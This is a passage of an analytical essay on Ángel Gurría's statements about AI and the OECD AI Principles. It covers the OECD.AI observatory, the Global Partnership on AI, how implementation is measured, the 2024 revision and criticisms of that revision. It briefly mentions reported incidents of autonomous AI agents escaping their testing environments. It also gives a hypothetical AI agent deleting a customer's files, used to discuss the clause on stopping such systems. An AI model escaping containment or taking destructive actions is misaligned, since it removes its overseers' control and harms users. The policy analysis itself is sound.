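According to the working paper, only 18 to 27% of the skills required in the highest-risk occupations, in the newer sense, are highly automatable, so these occupations are not necessarily about to disappear. (The 27% appears in both places by coincidence.) The paper predicts that the jobs will be reorganised and that the people in them will need retraining. In that respect, the newer figure resembles Gurría's 32% as much as his 14%.

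The number is also based on data older than the 2026 report it appears in. The OECD (2023) calculated the shares from 2019 employment, and the experts' ratings are at least three years old, a long time given how fast AI has improved. Newer OECD evidence in Karamanli's report complicates Gurría's picture of who is vulnerable. High-skilled workers are now the most exposed to AI, meaning that AI can assist with or take over more of their tasks, yet employment has grown most in the most exposed occupations. Karamanli also cites a 30% fall in entry-level employment among young people in 2025, but cautions that their prospects were worsening before the pandemic. Overall, Karamanli judges that it is perhaps too early for clear estimates.

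### The 2026 interview and the risks he named

Gurría spoke about AI again in Istanbul, five years after leaving the OECD. He was there for the TRT World Forum, a conference that Turkey's state broadcaster held on 6 and 7 November 2026 (Anadolu Ajansı, *TRT World Forum 2026 sona erdi*, 2026). The news agency Anadolu Ajansı published an interview with him in Turkish on 12 November, titled *Eski OECD Genel Sekreteri Gurria*.

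The interviewer asked how heavily indebted governments could strike a balance as investment in AI grew. Gurría replied that AI would spread everywhere. He compared it to globalisation, saying that governments could transform it or try to halt it, but neither they nor tight budgets would stop it. He said that regulatory frameworks were important and that growth policies had to focus on technology and make intensive use of AI.

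Gurría's comparison of AI with globalisation is less reassuring than he seems to have intended. Asked about the world economy, he called fragmentation, in trade and beyond it, the greatest fear we could have. But fragmentation is largely the result of governments reversing globalisation. If they can do that to trade, the comparison gives no reason to think they could not slow AI as well. It is better read as a claim that AI will be very hard to stop and that governments would do better to shape it.

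Fragmentation was the only economic danger he named. The rest of the interview concerns Turkey's role as a mediator, the war in Ukraine and tension in the Strait of Hormuz. He didn't mention discrimination, privacy or job losses, which were all prominent in 2019. Anadolu publishes shortened versions of its stories online, so he may have said more.

Loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer direct or shut down an advanced AI system, does not come up in the interview, the Barcelona and March 2019 speeches, the foreword, the magazine article or the account of the London lecture. Gurría came closest in Barcelona, where he listed "the safety of autonomous systems" among the ethical questions, a phrase that also covers driverless cars. In March he said that digital technologies should empower people and not control or impoverish them, but the concerns he raised alongside this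 were about jobs, privacy, market power and tax. In London he described AI as "just technology, a tool", whose effects depended on what people did with it.

The omission was not unusual for an economic policymaker in 2019, and his foreword presented the book as a guide to AI "in the present and near term". It is more noticeable in late 2026. In December the OECD's AI observatory published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, which starts from recent incidents in which autonomous AI agents escaped their testing environments.

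## What followed: the Observatory, the Global Partnership, national use and criticism

The OECD AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), which published that December paper, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) both started in Gurría's last 15 months at the OECD. GPAI is a coalition of governments, and the OECD agreed to host its secretariat. Much of the evidence on the Principles' effects since 2019 comes from OECD.AI, and therefore from the organisation that wrote them.

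### The Observatory and the Global Partnership

The OECD.AI website opened on 27 February 2020, during the first meeting of a new advisory network of AI experts. The OECD's *A platform to share and shape AI policies* lists its four parts as trends and data, policy areas, countries and initiatives, and guidance on the Principles. The site's core is a database of national AI policies, developed with the European Commission, that governments update themselves.

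Two of Gurría's senior colleagues fronted the launch. Gabriela Ramos, his chief of staff, called it a step towards "bringing the OECD AI principles to life". Ulrik Knudsen, a deputy secretary-general, said the project was "not OECD-centred" and would reach out to the rest of the world. The OECD quotes ten people in its account of the event, but not Gurría. Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, made the most practical remark, saying that officials discussing a policy inside government need to be able to cite what other countries do. A database could plausibly have a modest effect on policy by supplying those examples.

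The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) grew out of the Canadian and French G7 presidencies of 2018 and 2019, and the two countries formally proposed it at the Biarritz summit in August 2019. It started work on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members. France and Canada were joined by the rest of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Italy), the European Union, India, Korea, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Slovenia. GPAI's experts were to run research and pilot projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

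The OECD (2020) said that housing the secretariat in Paris would connect this technical work to international policymaking and let GPAI draw on the OECD's expertise. The OECD also expected to gain new evidence for its analysis and another way to spread its standards. GPAI kept its own council and steering committee, on which the OECD would sit only as a permanent observer.

In his statement that day, Gurría repeated his argument about trust, saying AI could help the world respond to Covid-19 provided people developed and used it "with trust, transparency and accountability". He also linked GPAI, a Franco-Canadian project, to his own organisation's standard by calling it "an initiative grounded in the OECD AI Principles".

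After four years of separation, GPAI and the OECD merged their work on AI at a summit in New Delhi in July 2024. The new partnership comprised the OECD's members, the European Union, Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries, according to the OECD. Joining GPAI is separate from adhering to the Recommendation. India was a founding member of GPAI and chaired it at the time of the merger, but was not among the Adherents the OECD listed at the end of 2023.

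### How the OECD measures implementation

In 2019 the Council told the digital policy committee to report on the Recommendation within five years. The OECD (2024) presented the report to ministers in May 2024, relying mainly on the OECD.AI database. Twice a year, the OECD invites contact points in 70 jurisdictions to enter their AI policies in a structured survey, including details such as budget and target group. In December 2023 it also sent a questionnaire to the national delegates on its AI working party, asking about difficulties and whether the Principles were still relevant.

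By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives. The 46 Adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. About 400 initiatives covered data, computing and other infrastructure, and about 290 covered research. Just over 200 dealt with skills and jobs, the subject Gurría had stressed most in London. The OECD found few efforts to monitor AI's effect on the labour market, and wrote that countries still needed training programmes that adequately reached low-skilled workers.

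The OECD concluded that "evidence indicates progress" on each of the ten principles and recommendations. The evidence is largely lists of initiatives, which count whether or not they have achieved anything. The OECD itself noted that few countries had arrangements for evaluating their strategies. Some of its examples can't be effects of the Principles. France's law on the transparency of government algorithms dates from 2016, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied for almost a year when the Council adopted the Recommendation. Other examples, such as Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, were still bills. Listing older laws is legitimate in a report on implementation, because a government can satisfy a principle with a law it already had, but it doesn't show whether the Principles influenced governments.

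The questionnaire provides even weaker evidence. The OECD wrote that most Adherents saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI, but only seven answered that question, according to a note under the chart. Seventeen answered the matching question about opportunities. Most governments reported positive outcomes from adhering. Some also reported difficulties, mainly in turning such general principles into practical measures. These complaints are probably more informative than the positive replies, since officials had little reason to invent them.

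The report is a self-assessment at several levels. Governments described their own policies. According to the OECD, the working party that developed the report consists mainly of national officials responsible for AI policy. The OECD then published a favourable judgement of its own standard. Anyone can look up the laws and strategies listed in the report, but its conclusions about progress deserve more caution.

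A newer tool, the OECD.AI Index, is more systematic. An early outline of the *AI Index* shows that the OECD originally meant it to inform the 2024 review, but the technical paper came out only on 19 February 2026. The Index combines 28 indicators into scores for five components, one for each of the five recommendations to governments, and for now covers only OECD members. The OECD cautions on the Index's website that it is neither a country ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation.

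The five values-based principles have no components. A country could therefore do well on research funding, computing power and training even if its banks never explained why they refused loans. The early outline had promised to assess whether policies were innovative, trustworthy and of benefit to people, but the last two are much harder to measure. The working party also heard presentations of the methodology and results five times, so officials from the countries being assessed could comment on how the OECD assessed them.

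### The definition and its borrowers

The Principles' clearest influence on other texts is their definition of an AI system, which the Council rewrote on 8 November 2023. In the 2019 version, people set the system's objectives, while in the new one objectives may be "explicit or implicit", which suits systems that pick up aims from their training data that nobody wrote down. The system "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and it may keep adapting after release. The word "content" made clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, which produces text, images or video. It is less clear whether the new wording covers a program that only follows hand-written rules, because it is debatable whether such a program infers anything.

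According to the OECD, its definition is used in both the EU's AI Act and the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention's drafters also used the OECD's proposed new description of an AI system's life cycle. They finalised their text in March 2024, about seven weeks before the OECD's own Council adopted that description. The OECD says the United States and the United Nations also use its definitions in laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance.

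Borrowed wording is good evidence of influence because the texts can be compared directly. But the influence ran in both directions. The OECD's 2023 change from "real" to "physical" environments was partly meant to align its text with other international processes. A definition also settles only what a law covers. The AI Act's bans, its checks on high-risk systems before sale and its monitoring afterwards have no counterpart in the Recommendation. Some of the Act's duties, such as those on transparency and human oversight, resemble the Principles, though the EU could have arrived at them in other ways.

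Governments that adopted the principles themselves have mostly done so through soft law. The United Kingdom based the cross-sector principles in its 2023 white paper on the OECD's and left regulators to apply them in their own fields. Israel drew on the OECD principles for a draft policy with non-binding ethical principles. Korea, Italy and Türkiye incorporated them into their AI strategies, and Korea also included them in its ethical standards. Denmark and Ireland incorporated them into guidelines for the public sector, and Lithuania used some of the principles.

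It is less clear how much any of these governments changed policy because of the OECD. A ministry may cite an international standard to support something it had already decided to do. Japan, for example, reported referring to the Principles in several government initiatives, but its minister had been calling for common AI principles since 2016, three years before the OECD had any. Showing a change of policy would require an earlier draft that officials altered to fit the Principles, or legislators naming them as a reason for acting, as Australia's did with the privacy guidelines. The 2024 report contains many citations and some borrowing, but it documents no case with either kind of evidence. Mathias Cormann, Gurría's successor, called the Principles "a global reference point" in the OECD's announcement of the 2024 revision, and the evidence supports that description.

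### The 2024 revision

On 3 May 2024 ministers adopted a broader revision based on the report's conclusions, mainly because of generative AI. AI actors' duty to respect human rights and democratic values now includes addressing misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. Their safeguards should also cover deliberate or accidental misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. Ministers also added intellectual property to the list of risks to manage, explicitly mentioned environmental sustainability, and called on governments to cooperate so that their different AI rules can work together.

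The most significant addition for safety is a clause on stopping AI systems. If a system risks causing undue harm or "exhibit[s] undesired behaviour", there should be mechanisms to override, repair or decommission it safely. The OECD proposed this in light of discussions about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Gurría had not raised that danger in his 2019 speeches, and the OECD added the clause three years after he left.

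The clause is loosely worded. The mechanisms should exist "as appropriate", and people should be able to use them "as needed". The clause also does not specify who must provide them, although the accountability principle makes AI actors answerable for respecting it. If a company's AI agent begins deleting a customer's files, the company should have a way to halt it. But a company that had built no such control could argue that none had seemed appropriate for an office assistant, and the text would not settle the dispute.

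The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, wants a firmer requirement. The recommendations for 2025 in its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* include human oversight throughout a system's life cycle with a "Termination Obligation", which would require ending a system's operation rather than only having a means to do so where appropriate.

### Enforcement, wording and membership

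The most obvious objection to the Principles is that nobody enforces them. Several Adherents raised a similar concern, telling the OECD that the Principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks without measures such as regulation. The reporting duty is also light. The committee must report again within five years of the revision, by 2029, and at least once every ten years after that. The database and the Index provide more frequent information, but neither carries a consequence for a government that does badly.

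*Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post that gives its authors' views and not the organisation's official position, argues that a non-binding text lets countries with different legal systems and resources adapt it at a manageable pace. It adds that adopting the text is still a strong commitment, which governments often carry out by changing their laws. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a binding treaty would have taken longer and might have attracted fewer signatures. But the Principles' effect then depends on national legislators, who deserve much of the credit for whatever protection results.

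Phrases such as "as appropriate" are open to a related objection, because they let governments and companies judge for themselves what is required. The blog post's general argument for flexibility would apply here too, since AI changes quickly and countries in very different circumstances have to be able to use the text. But the bloggers' description of the Principles as "actionable, clear standards" is harder to accept, because governments had just told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning the Principles into action. Some asked for detailed guidelines, technical standards and certification. The OECD has tried to meet this need outside the text, with a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a framework for classifying AI systems, which the US standards agency has used in its own guidance on AI risk. That seems sensible, since the Council would struggle to renegotiate technical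 detail every year. However, governments commit themselves to less by adhering to the Principles when more of the practical content is in optional guidance.

Most Adherents are OECD members, and most of those are rich. The eight non-members at the end of 2023 were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine, so no country in sub-Saharan Africa had joined. The total had also stopped growing for a time, since *AI Watch*, published by the law firm White & Case, already counted 46 governments as of July 2021.

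Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025. The OECD's website lists 47 Adherents, but Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) describes the kingdom as one of ten non-members to adhere, which would bring the total to 48. The discrepancy may arise because the OECD counts the European Union in some totals but not others.

In reply, the OECD can point out that any country may adhere, that the G20 version won the support of China, India and Indonesia, and that GPAI now includes Senegal. These extensions are real, but newcomers mostly accept a text that others negotiated. Wider membership also creates a difficulty, because a country can report many policies and still poorly protect the rights the Principles mention. The Saudi newspaper presented adherence as an achievement and added that the kingdom ranked third in the world in the OECD's observatory. That ranking cannot refer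 to the Index, which came out later and covers only members, but it may reflect the number of policies reported.

### The right to contest a decision

A more specific criticism is that the 2024 revision weakened people's ability to contest decisions that AI systems make about them. The two versions of the transparency principle are short enough to compare directly.

| | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
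| Plain information on factors and logic | For people whom the system affects adversely | For everyone the system affects, but only "where feasible and useful" |
| Purpose of that information | To challenge the outcome | To understand the output |
| Basis for a challenge | The plain information on factors and logic | Unspecified information that makes a challenge possible |
| Sources of data | Not mentioned | Included, on the same condition |

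The 2024 text still provides for challenging a result, in a separate clause to which "where feasible and useful" does not apply. But it changes the information a person can expect to have for a challenge. In 2019 a challenge was to be based on plain information about "the factors, and the logic" behind the decision. In 2024 the Council moved that explanation to the clause on understanding, made it conditional, and joined the items with "and/or", so a company might supply the factors without the logic.

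The difference could be considerable for the applicant who was refused a loan. Under the older wording, the bank should explain which factors counted against the application. Under the newer wording, it could reply that explaining its model is not feasible and send only a copy of the data it had used. The applicant might notice that the data included a debt already repaid, but would not know whether it had affected the decision. A good counterargument is that the separate clause should still require the bank to give its grounds, because an applicant can hardly challenge a refusal without knowing them. A regulator sympathetic to the applicant could accept this, but the applicant would have to argue for something that the 2019 text stated outright.

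The revision also improved the principle by saying that people should learn about a system's capabilities and limitations, and by extending the explanation to everyone affected by a decision, including those who benefited from it. The OECD described the changes as clarifying what information AI actors should provide. When it discussed the principle in the 2024 report, it did not explain why the information should become conditional. The criticism is therefore right about the explanation, but it is wrong if it means that the Council removed people's ability to challenge a decision.
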